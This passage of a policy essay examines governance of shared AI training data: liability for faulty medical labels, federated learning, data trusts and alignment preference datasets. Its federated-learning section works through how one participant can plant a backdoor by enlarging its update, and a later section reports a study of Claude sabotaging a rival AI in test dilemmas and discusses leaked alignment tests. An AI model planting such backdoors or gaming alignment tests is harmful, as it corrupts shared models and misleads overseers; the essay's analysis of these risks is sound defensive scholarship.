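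Early compliance with transparency mandates has been poor, according to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026). In its statement, OpenAI mentions public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, but a photographer could not tell from this whether a particular picture was included. Orr adds that copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to be vague.

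Orr thinks more detail would not be enough, because a list of contents does not explain why developers made their choices. For example, outsiders don't know how AI companies' web crawlers select pages, and the selection can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Developers also write their documentation afterwards, as a tidy sequence of steps. This hides the points where they could have chosen differently and where someone might have objected.

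The lung scans give this argument some support. A summary that listed "20,000 scans from twenty hospitals" would be accurate but almost useless to the patient's lawyer, who would want to know why the curator accepted the diagnoses without a second reading and why the company didn't test the model on scans from a hospital it had left out of training.

A team can easily invent reasons for its decisions after an accident, and outsiders can check those reasons less easily than a list of sources. A photographer who wants to know whether a picture is in a dataset needs the list, however little it explains. The most useful rule would probably require both an exact list of sources and a dated record of the main decisions, written when the team made them. Courts could then obtain the record in a dispute even if the public never saw it.

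### Who should pay?

Many economists and lawyers would place liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. In a data pool, different parties can prevent different parts of the harm.

| Party | What it could do about the wrong labels | Likely response to full liability |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Check labels against patients' records | Stop sharing data |
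| Curator | Compare hospitals and keep source labels | Close the pool or charge for it |
| Host | Pass on corrections | Refuse risky uploads |
| Developer | Test on hospitals left out of training | Insure, raise prices and demand warranties |

The hospital could have fixed the spreadsheet at the lowest cost, but it gave its scans away for free, and full liability would make sharing them not worth the risk. If claims against the model came to €2 million and the twenty hospitals shared them equally, each would owe €100,000. The company could spread the same sum over 200 clinics at €10,000 each, and could insure against it. If the hospitals were liable, small ones would probably leave the pool first, and the model would then have less training data about their patients.

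Full liability for curators has a similar problem. Many curators are universities or charities, and few could pay damages for a serious injury. If they closed their pools, companies with large private collections would benefit.

The developer is in the best position to compensate the patient. It chose the data, decided that the model was ready, and earns money from selling it. It can also put pressure on those who supply the data, because a company that expects to pay for bad labels has a reason to prefer pools that identify each record's source and to pay for better warranties. Holding the developer liable seems unfair because it can't see a hospital's original records, but it can decline to sell a model it can't test.

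The developer can be made to pay first without excusing a careless hospital. The directive lets a manufacturer that has compensated a victim seek a contribution from other parties liable under it. If diagnoses are mere information, the hospital isn't liable under the directive, so the developer would need a contract or a claim under national law. Contracts could make contributors liable for negligence up to a fixed limit, and for dishonesty without limit. The developer would still have to prove what effect the wrong labels had, which requires knowing which scans came from which hospital.

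European politicians disagree about whether the current rules are enough. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for fault-based claims in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

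The charger example is a good argument for the Product Liability Directive but a weaker one for further rules about the same kind of injury, because the Directive already covers the patient with the missed tumour. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act regulates developers' conduct but does not provide compensation.

New legislation would matter more for harms that the directive leaves out. A job applicant whom a model rejects because of biased training data can claim only under other laws, as can a business that loses money. The directive also covers only products put on the market or into service. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent accidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. If a laboratory robot trained on pooled recordings hits a visitor during an experiment, the visitor would probably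 have to prove that somebody was negligent.

The directive also can't help a patient if the liable company has gone bankrupt. It allows countries to set up compensation funds for such cases, but doesn't require them to. Many medical AI companies are small, so compulsory insurance might do more for injured patients than another rule about who is at fault.

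## Who should hold the data, and who should decide?

A court can order someone to pay for a faulty dataset, but only those who control the files can correct them. With hospital scans, one central host or the hospitals themselves may control the files, and this choice also affects who can find a fault.

### Three ways to hold a pool

In the simplest arrangement, one host holds everything, as The Cancer Imaging Archive does. Its curators can compare any two files, so they can notice when two hospitals have sent scans of the same patient, and they only have to make a correction once. But the host can't control copies that people download, and some hospitals can't or won't let scans leave their own computers.

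In federated learning, each contributor keeps its data, such as scans, and trains a copy of a shared model on it. Contributors share the changes to the model but never the data.

The third option is a secure processing environment, a closed computer system in which outsiders can analyse data but can take out only their results. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) gives the example of Kapseli, which belongs to Finland's health data authority, Findata. Under the EU's 2025 regulation on health data, the operator of such a system must admit only people named in a permit, show them only the data the permit covers, and keep logs of what they do. Checking what leaves the system is harder when the result is a trained model, because a model can memorise some of its training data.

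### One round of federated learning

Federated training repeats the same steps many times:

1. A central server sends every hospital the current version of the model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans for a short time.
3. Each hospital sends back the changes to the model's parameters.
4. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more scans, and applies the average to the shared model.

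Suppose three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, and one parameter starts at 0.50. Training raises it by 0.10 at the first hospital, leaves it unchanged at the second and lowers it by 0.30 at the third. The average change, weighted by number of scans, is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, so the next round starts from 0.53.

The method works on a large scale. In 2022 Pati and colleagues trained a model to outline brain tumours using scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. It did considerably better than a model trained on a small public dataset, but that comparison doesn't show whether pooling the scans in one place would have worked better.

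### What joint training hides

Nobody can inspect the whole pool in a federated network. If two hospitals treated the same patient, no curator can compare the scans. A developer who wants to know why the model misses certain tumours has to ask each hospital to look. The hospitals can count their cases and test the model on their own scans, but the developer cannot check the results. Each hospital's weight in the average depends on how many scans it reports having, and the server cannot check that number either.

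Federated learning does help with accountability in one way, because every update comes from a known hospital and so effectively carries a source label. The server can compare the updates, and the network can repeat the training without one hospital to see what changes.

An attacker can exploit the averaging. If the third hospital multiplies its change by ten and sends −3.00, the average becomes 0.06 − 0.30 = −0.24, and the parameter falls to 0.26. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that one participant could plant a backdoor in a shared model in a single round by enlarging its update in this way. A server with access to the individual updates can compare −3.00 with 0.10 and 0, then reject it or cap its size.

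But the server may not be able to see the separate updates. Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues warn in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* that an update can reveal something about the scans behind it, so some networks hide each one with secure aggregation. In one version, each hospital first multiplies its change by its weight, which gives 0.06, 0 and −0.03. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its weighted change and the other subtracts. With secret numbers of 5, 4 and 2, the server might receive 9.06, −3.00 and −6.03. These still add up to 0.03, but no single number reveals a hospital's update.

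If the third hospital sends its tenfold update, the server receives a total of −6.30 instead of −6.03. The server may notice that the total looks odd, but it can't tell whether anything is wrong or which hospital is responsible. Methods that compare sources to find a corrupt one can't work when the individual updates are hidden. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a hidden update is below a size limit, which would stop the tenfold update but not a small harmful one.

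### Rules for a federated network

Bottomly's team published its framework for American academic medical centres in February 2026. One gap it identifies is the lack of shared accountability between institutions that train a model together. The framework rates the data and the model separately as high or low risk, and the two ratings together determine how much review a project needs. A simple model trained on de-identified records for research gets a quick review. Adding genetic data can make the data high-risk, so reviewers must also check whether the model memorises patient data and how well it resists attack. A language model that will advise doctors, trained on health records and genetic data, gets the fullest review.

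One "prime site" sets up the network, and a committee with members from the participating sites approves and oversees the work. Each site sets its own access rules. Bottomly and colleagues expect disputes over whether the prime site may send its own code to the others. Sending it directly would save the prime site from waiting for staff elsewhere to install every update, but the other hospitals would then be running another institution's program next to their patients' records.

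For projects where both data and model are high-risk, the framework requires extra protection. One option is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single patient has much effect on an update, but often makes the model less accurate. Another is homomorphic encryption, which lets the server combine updates without decrypting them. In NVIDIA's tests, it added 20% to training time and made messages 15 times larger. A network that chooses encryption can no longer examine individual updates in the projects where a harmful one could do the most damage. Combining the updates on hardware that keeps its memory sealed even from the machine's owner might avoid this problem, because a program there could check each update and release only the average.

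Bottomly and colleagues also suggest that the site with the most experience of AI governance should lead the evaluation of models. That would save work, but the prime site is often responsible for the model too, so it could be judging its own product. They present the framework as an illustration and have not validated it. Two of them work for NVIDIA, which makes the software they use as their example.

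### How EUCAIM combines the three arrangements

EUCAIM, the European cancer imaging federation, uses all three arrangements. A hospital can transfer its scans to a central store, called a reference node, or keep them on its own computers and link those to the network. Hospitals that keep their scans must also provide computing power and promise a certain level of service. *Empowering cancer research in Europe* presents the central store as the option for hospitals that can't or don't want to meet these requirements. Because keeping control of the scans costs money, the hospitals with the least money are the most likely to hand theirs over.

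A researcher who wants breast scans of women under 50 can sign in to EUCAIM's website and search all the linked collections, but the search returns only the number of matching patients. To use the scans, the researcher applies through the catalogue to an access committee advised by experts in imaging, data protection and AI ethics. The committee checks both the researcher and their institution. A legal representative of the institution must accept EUCAIM's terms, and each user must promise in writing not to identify patients. The researcher then works in an isolated online workspace with approved software. The system logs what the researcher does, and the researcher can export results only through a monitored channel.

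Federated training is the least developed part. In early 2025 EUCAIM had a prototype in which a central server coordinated each round.

Strict anonymisation may prevent hospitals such as La Fe from correcting a wrong diagnosis, and the secure workspace could help. The EU regulation allows researchers to use coded data in a secure environment without each patient's explicit consent, even if the hospital keeps the key to the codes. With the key, the hospital could still find the scan and correct the diagnosis. EUCAIM generally prefers to make re-identification practically impossible, though Martínez Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that some data protection authorities doubt whether its method counts as anonymisation.

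In March 2026, EUCAIM had 83 datasets covering 106,968 people, with more than 10 million images, and 203 registered users from 16 countries. The figure of 167 data holders in 29 countries includes institutions that had only shown interest in joining. These numbers measure take-up, but not how long the committee takes to decide, how often it refuses, or whether hospitals correct faults that users report.

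The EUCAIM consortium has no legal existence separate from its members. It plans to become a permanent European body, but for now its partner institutions have to divide the legal duties among themselves by contract. The consortium can't pay compensation because it can't own anything, so a patient with a complaint needs to know which partner is responsible.

### One organisation in charge

Where the data is stored doesn't determine who makes the rules. The quickest solution is to let one company, laboratory or charity decide. Mozilla Data Collective, a website for sharing and selling datasets, is a mixed case, because contributors control their own datasets and Mozilla controls the site. It grew out of Common Voice, to which more than half a million volunteers contributed speech. Gillin (2026) reports in *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* that some of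 them began to ask who profited from their recordings. Contributors to the new site can share data openly, restrict it to research or certain countries, or charge for it. The site lists more than 470 datasets.

Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025) let Mozilla screen a dataset before listing it, remove it without notice if it appears to break the content rules, and suspend the contributor's account. Contributors keep ownership, but they must enforce their own licences and cover Mozilla's losses from any dispute with a user. A small language community can therefore forbid commercial use of its recordings, but it would have to take legal action itself if a large company ignored the ban. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Use* (2025) require users whose accounts Mozilla closes to delete their copies, subject to the dataset's licence. Those terms also exempt Mozilla from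 any duty to check the datasets it lists.

The Mozilla Foundation lists watermarks, user-specific tags and "data poisoning" among its safeguards against misuse. Tags could help trace a leaked copy. Poisoning presumably targets people who take data without permission, but honest users need to be sure their copies haven't been poisoned.

### A committee of contributors

BigScience shared decisions much more widely. In this one-year project, more than 1,000 researchers built the ROOTS corpus, 1.6 terabytes of text in dozens of languages, and trained the language model BLOOM on it. Working groups chose and documented many of the sources. The groups included people who could read the text they were selecting. Tarkowski and Warso note that a lack of fluent contributors was the main limit on the range of languages.

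BigScience also designed a longer-term system, which Jernite and colleagues described in 2022. Organisations in different regions would host the data under local law, and a central stewardship body would represent the parties and coordinate common rules. But the team needed the text in one place for the training run. The project is therefore better evidence that a large group can build a corpus together than that it can look after one for ten years.

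About 38% of ROOTS came from a filtered web crawl. The people who wrote those pages mostly didn't know they were contributing and weren't in any working group. A search tool released in 2023 partly included them by letting anyone search the whole corpus for a phrase, even in parts they couldn't download.

Another weakness of a committee of contributors is that its members judge one another. A hospital that votes to expel a partner may later need that partner's vote or its patients for a trial.

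### Data trusts

In a data trust, people entrust their rights over their data to a trustee, who has a legal duty to act in their interest. Garrido-Merchán describes a proposal by Delacroix and Lawrence for many trusts with different terms, so that people could choose one and switch to another if they disliked its decisions. A trustee for lung patients could refuse to let a company use their scans, or demand that a curator correct them. A hospital's representative on a steering committee has no such duty to patients and may put the hospital's interests first.

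A data cooperative is similar, but its members own it and vote on its rules, as in a credit union.

Both ideas answer a real complaint, since data subjects have little say in most pools. But *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) finds that few such schemes have worked in practice and even fewer have grown. Cost is one likely reason, because a trustee needs staff and lawyers, while any one patient's scan is worth very little to a developer. Patients also have to join, which they won't do if they don't know they are in a dataset.

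### A commons with graduated penalties

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed together for generations. These groups tended to have clear membership and rules that fitted local conditions, which members could help change. They also tended to have monitors who answered to the members, penalties that started small and grew, and a cheap way to settle disputes. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone cutting grass out of season might demand only some money or saké, but a persistent offender could be banished.

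Garrido-Merchán argues that these principles suit AI data, and that federated networks are weak on penalties because they can only exclude a member. That seems too pessimistic when the server can inspect each update, since it can then cap a hospital's influence or leave it out for a few rounds. In a shared pool of robot recordings, a laboratory that mislabels its attempts might first get a private request to correct the labels. The next step could be a public warning on its data, followed by a period when another laboratory must approve every upload. Expulsion would come last, except for deliberate fraud. Small penalties are useful because members will impose them, and because they give an honest laboratory with unusual data a chance to explain.

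Monitoring could also take little work. If the 34 laboratories in Open X-Embodiment split a spot check of 1,200 recordings, each would watch about 35.

The comparison with villages has limits. Villagers depended on the pasture and could see one another using it, while most users of a public dataset have never contributed to it and nobody can watch how they use it. Expulsion is also a weaker penalty, because an expelled laboratory can keep the data it has already downloaded.

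Tarkowski and Warso, of the think tank Open Future, propose that a trusted institution should manage a dataset together with a community that has a say in its rules. They cite Wikipedia, where a foundation supports the site and volunteers write the articles and develop many of the rules. Wikipedia has lasted more than two decades, which is good evidence for this combination. But nobody outside the hospital can check a diagnosis against its sources and correct it, as any reader can with a Wikipedia article.

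### A prototype for the US health department

*Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. The research organisation NORC developed the framework for the US Department of Health and Human Services, working with department staff, but it is not official policy. A committee that includes researchers, clinicians, and contributors or patients would oversee the rules. Data stewards would check each dataset's quality, privacy and documentation, and technical staff would run the system. Low-risk data would be open to everyone, while sensitive data would require a data use agreement.

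Contributors would keep ownership of their data, and their agreements would limit how long the repository could hold it. The limit would give a hospital a regular chance to leave, but a researcher who wants to repeat an old experiment might find the data gone. The repository would review its governance at least once a year and publish the results, and anyone refused access could appeal. Nobody has tried out the framework, and it has no rule for expelling a contributor.

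| Arrangement | Who admits or refuses data | Who expels a contributor | Who corrects data | Who pays | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Data Collective | Mozilla | Mozilla | The contributor; Mozilla can remove it | Downloaders, through a planned fee | Hundreds of datasets, little on outcomes |
| BigScience | Working groups | Working groups could drop a source | Working groups, during the project | A public computing grant and researchers' unpaid time | One large corpus and a model |
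| Data trust | Trustee | Trustee, under the trust's terms | The data's holder, at the trustee's demand | Unsettled | Few working examples |
| Ostrom's commons | Members, under their own rules | Members, after smaller penalties | Members | Members, in money or work | Strong for natural resources, thin for data |
| US prototype | Stewards, under the committee's rules | No rule | The contributor, with the repository | No named funder | No trial |

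### Paying for the long term

Whoever has the power to correct data also needs the money to do it years later. Project grants are poorly suited to this because they pay for building a pool and then end. EUCAIM has designed subscriptions, per-use fees and a free basic service with paid extras, and planned to test them in the project's last year. According to the Mozilla Foundation, contributors to Mozilla Data Collective are to receive the whole licence fee, while downloaders pay the platform a further 5%. The platform earns nothing from this charge when a dataset is free.

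Wikimedia charges large companies for a convenient feed of Wikipedia's content, which anyone can still read and copy for free. A data pool could similarly charge commercial developers for fast access, support and notice of corrections. The corrections themselves should remain free, since a laboratory that can't pay would otherwise keep training on data that the curator knows is wrong.

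## What would a shared dataset for AI alignment need?

Researchers already share a lot of alignment data, most of it conversations with AI models and people's judgements of the answers. No instrument can measure which of two answers is better, so a curator needs other ways to tell a faulty judgement from an unusual one.

### What people already share

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that volunteers made on a website, where they wrote messages as either the user or the assistant and ranked one another's replies. The site automatically removed messages that several people had flagged as spam. Moderators reviewed messages flagged for hate speech or personal details, and a "Trollboard" showed them which users had attracted the most complaints. A small number of enthusiasts did much of the work, and most of the 270 people who answered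 a survey were young men.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains people's ratings of language models' answers. Participants, who were paid £9 an hour, talked with the models about subjects they chose, including controversial ones, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Each rating links to a coded profile with the participant's age, religion, country and own description of their values.

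For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, people chose the best of four answers according to their own opinion. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) used attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the question, and removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so users of the data can see how opinions vary.

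The Tülu 3 training dataset combines other pooled datasets. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, gathered 23.3 million prompts from 21 datasets and selected 939,344 for fine-tuning, according to *Tulu 3* (2024). It excluded ShareGPT, a popular collection of chatbot conversations, because the people who had posted them online had not agreed to their use in training. Other datasets already included ShareGPT data, so the institute also removed part of one and rejected another completely.

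| Collection | Contributors | Size | Who wrote the answers | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages, 461,292 ratings | Mostly volunteers | A few people supplied much of it |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants, born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations | 21 models | English speakers only |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid participants in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | One model, Llama 3.3 70B | Participants needed some English |
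| Tülu 3 (fine-tuning) | 19 datasets | 939,344 prompts | People and several models | Some sources contained test questions |

### Errors and disagreements

Outside audits of preference data began late. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) examined Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which dates from 2022, and reported no known earlier external audit of a preference dataset. Only one person judged each prompt, so the dataset doesn't show where judges would have disagreed.

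Estimates of its error rate depend heavily on the method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of unreliable labels at 39%. For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three people checked the preferred answers to 50 questions and found more than 40% of them incorrect. But an incorrect preferred answer doesn't prove the judge made a mistake, because the judge had to choose between two answers and the other may have been worse.

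*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a search for labeling errors in the dataset's 8,552 test pairs. A program flagged 450 pairs as suspicious, and AI models from three companies reviewed the labels. One model confirmed 191 errors, at least two agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong, so adding more models does not establish the true number of errors.

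Much of the disagreement between people comes from real differences of opinion or ambiguous questions rather than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites research on two other preference datasets, in which judges disagreed on more than 30% of examples and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced most disagreements to vague requests and differing tastes in style.

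Some recorded preferences may not reflect real opinions. People often answer survey questions they have never thought about, then answer differently the next time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent judges from the data, which changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Raw agreement rates can also mislead. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people judged whether an AI agent's response had left out something it should have included, and pairs of judges agreed 75.8% of the time. But they marked an omission in only 16.5% of responses, so two people marking responses at random at that rate would agree 0.165² + 0.835² = 72.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.758 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724) = 0.12. The judges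 saw only the responses, not the agent's long record of work, which probably made omissions harder to spot.

A low kappa can also mean that the categories don't fit the people using them. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found the lowest kappa in its audit, 0.13, in a Kenyan dataset of extreme speech, even though the dataset's makers had recruited local fact-checkers.

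### When models write the data

In most of these collections, people judged answers written by AI models, which limits the preferences they can express. The Community Alignment team asked 21 models for sets of four answers to everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion and family ties. When the team told a model to write four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. A religious participant who sees four secular answers has to choose one, and the dataset records a preference for a secular answer. A later user can discover this only if the record includes the rejected answers and how the model produced them.

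How a model writes a training example can matter more than the behaviour the example shows. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could sabotage a rival AI. They trained it on about 30 million tokens of similar stories in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values, and deleted those instructions before training. This cut misconduct to about 3%.

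Another, smaller dataset consists of conversations in which an AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. A model trained on three million tokens of these conversations did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of the test-like stories, and it behaved better on a broader assessment. Claude wrote the conversations in several steps, the last of which was to revise each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

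Someone who downloaded the advice data with and without the revision might label both versions "gives ethical advice" and expect similar results. A shared dataset should therefore record which model wrote each answer, the model provider's terms of use at the time, any instructions the curator removed, and each round of rewriting.

The results also show why even a small contribution to an alignment dataset deserves attention. A few million tokens of conversation can improve or worsen a model's behavior in situations that look nothing like the training data. In robotics, by contrast, a curator might reasonably leave the smallest datasets until last.

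### Six institutions and one prompt

Suppose six institutions each ask 20 people to compare two answers to the same prompt: "My mother has cancer and doesn't know. Should we tell her?" Answer 1 advises telling her plainly. Answer 2 advises letting the family decide how much she hears.

| Institution | Chose answer 1 | Chose answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 |
| B | 15 | 5 |
| C | 17 | 3 |
| D | 14 | 6 |
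| E | 4 | 16 |
| F | 5 | 15 |

Institutions E and F disagree with the other four and have similar figures. At E, a script swapped the two answers before saving the votes, so 16 of its people actually chose answer 1. F recorded its votes correctly, but it recruited people in a place where families often shield a sick parent from bad news.

Although no test can prove which answer is right, a curator with detailed enough records can check whether 20 people made the choices in each row under the stated instructions.

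| Field in each record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Institution and a code for the judge | One person casting many votes |
| Judge's country, language and relevant background | A disagreement that follows a social group |
| Full instructions, with version and language | Judges who were answering different questions |
| Everything the judge saw, in order | Swapped answers or missing context |
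| Model behind each answer, its instructions and terms | A narrow choice of answers, or limits on reuse |
| Original vote, date and written reason | A vote that contradicts its reason |
| Results on attention tests and repeated questions | Carelessness, or an opinion that doesn't last |
| How the institution selected the records | Inconvenient records left out |

The written reasons reveal E's mistake, because people who praised honesty appear to have chosen the less honest answer. E also disagrees with the others on almost every prompt, including attention tests with one sensible answer. F passes those tests and differs mainly on questions about family. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes a similar distinction between error and opinion. A record that rates the chosen answer as worse than the rejected one contradicts itself and counts as an error, but two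 records can both be valid if people prefer the same answer and rate its quality differently.

The instructions could also explain a disagreement. If F had told its judges to follow a hospital's policy while the others asked their judges for personal opinions, the votes would measure different things, and the curator should not combine them.

An attacker could produce F's figures too, and could use an AI model to write 20 believable reasons. Careless attackers leave signs, such as votes that all arrive within a few minutes or that always favour one company's product. To catch a careful one, the curator could have someone else recruit 50 new people from the same population and give them the same instructions. If only 10 of them chose answer 2, luck would be very unlikely to explain F's 15 out of 20. The curator can't afford to do this for every prompt, but could do it for a sample of those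 where one institution's answers differ from the rest.

### How an agreement rule removes a minority

If the curator keeps only the institutions that agree with the majority, without investigating, it removes F's honest votes along with E's error. Answer 2 then has 18 of the remaining 80 votes, or 22.5%. It would have had 37 of 120, or 31%, if the curator had corrected E and kept F. If the curator also stores only the winning answer, the dataset contains no record of the disagreement. Consensus distillation, which trains a model on what its sources agree on, can have the same effect.

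A curator can also drop any prompt on which people disagree. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), reviewers excluded a few items when they could not agree which response best fitted the religious framework they were applying. That makes sense for a dataset meant to represent a single framework, but in a general pool it would remove many of the questions on which people most need careful answers. Kutasov's team thinks a model falls back on habits from its earlier training where its safety training has gaps, so leaving a subject out does not make the model neutral about it.

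A developer who keeps all the votes must still choose how to count them. Kirk and colleagues simulated groups of Americans choosing one language model for everyone. Compared with representative groups of 100, groups of 100 white people tended to choose models that did better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

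In the cancer example, the developer could give F a sixth of the influence, weight F's view by the size of the population it represents, or give that view more weight for users in that region. The model could also ask how the family usually handles such news before giving advice. The data can inform this choice, but the developer has to make it, so the dataset should keep the original votes and the developer should publish its rule for combining them.

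### Tests that stop working

Once a test question is public, developers may train on it, often without noticing. Tülu 3 looked for training prompts that shared runs of eight tokens with test questions, and treated a question as leaked if such runs covered more than half of it. It removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset for this reason. The method catches a copied problem with new numbers but can miss a reworded one.

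Just as a leaked mathematics test makes a model look more capable than it is, a leaked alignment test can make a model look safer than it is. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on cases resembling their alignment test, it misbehaved less on the test but not on separate audits. A developer would lose a warning sign and still have much of the problem. They ran their main experiments on models whose initial training ended before Anthropic publicly described the test, so that training could not have included the description.

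A shared dataset needs a private set of test items that neither contributors nor developers can see. A host could run each model on them, return only a score, and limit the number of attempts. Companies can also test one another's models without exchanging the questions, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. But outsiders can't find wrong labels in a test they can't read, so a few independent auditors should see the private items, and the host should publish old ones when it replaces them.

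### Which practices carry over

The source labels used in robotics datasets also work well for alignment data, because fine-tuning usually takes so little compute that developers can retrain a model several times, leaving out a different contributor each time. When the Tülu 3 team left out its safety datasets, one model's average score on safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores hardly changed. Laboratories also need to write down their conventions. As a robotics laboratory has to explain its coordinates, an alignment laboratory has to explain whether "preferred" means more truthful, more polite or closer to company policy.

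Moral advice has no equivalent of the robotics checks that compare a movement with the geometry of the arm. Software can still find a vote that contradicts the explanation given for it, but it can't treat a vote as a fault just because it is unusual.

The host of a pooled alignment dataset could borrow several practices from medicine, including signed statements from contributors, permanent version numbers and keeping all of one person's records in either the training or the test data. The host should be more cautious than in medicine about removing personal background, because a curator may need to know a judge's religion to understand a disagreement, whereas a patient's religion isn't needed to detect tumours. But a profile like those in PRISM could identify someone from a country with few participants. The host could therefore publish broad categories, keep the detailed profiles in a secure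 environment, and hold the key linking codes to people so that they can withdraw.

Medical curators aim to have a person look at everything, which is harder to justify when the material is abusive. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* notes that some curators limit repeated labelling to protect their annotators. The languages with the fewest annotators then get the least checking. A curator could hide the worst passages by default or rotate the work, though each annotator in a small group would still handle more of the abusive material.

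A shared alignment dataset can borrow tools for repair from web corpora, such as file hashes and public lists of withdrawn items. It does not need to take material without asking, as web corpora do, because judges know that they are taking part. The curator can ask for their consent at the start and explain what will happen if they change their minds. The Tülu 3 team insisted on a clear origin for its data and still kept real conversations, by replacing ShareGPT with WildChat. Disclosure laws in Europe and California are little help with these details because they require only summaries.

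### Open release or restricted access

Supporters of open release argue that alignment research shouldn't depend on a few companies. Kilcher and colleagues say that keeping good feedback data in a few laboratories shuts other researchers out, and that open data lets people see how harmful material is filtered. Kirk and colleagues describe alignment data as a public good. As with LAION-5B, outsiders could look for faults in Anthropic's dataset only because it was public.

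The case for restricted access is strongest for records that could help someone do harm. A log of an AI agent breaking into a computer may contain a method that still works, and a list of prompts that got past a model's refusals shows attackers what to try. Companies' logs can also contain customers' messages and private code. Supporters of openness can reply that determined attackers will find the same methods, and that defenders need to study them. That argument is convincing for weaknesses that developers have fixed, but much less so for those they haven't.

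Supporters of restriction can answer the point about audits by offering auditors supervised access. As with hospital scans, auditors would have to be free to publish what they found. Someone other than the data's owner should also decide who gets access, or a company could refuse the researchers most likely to ask about its worst records.

It seems best to set access by type of record. Ordinary preference judgements can be open, with judges identified by code and their backgrounds given in broad categories. Private tests and working attacks should stay restricted, but the host can publish how many there are, who supplied them and how contributors selected them. The host could release the record of an attack once developers have had time to fix the weakness, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

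OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Setting standards is different from pooling data, but such a body could agree on a common format for preference judgements and records of misconduct. Each company could then record the necessary details while the people who made the data can still supply them, even if agreeing on what to share takes years.
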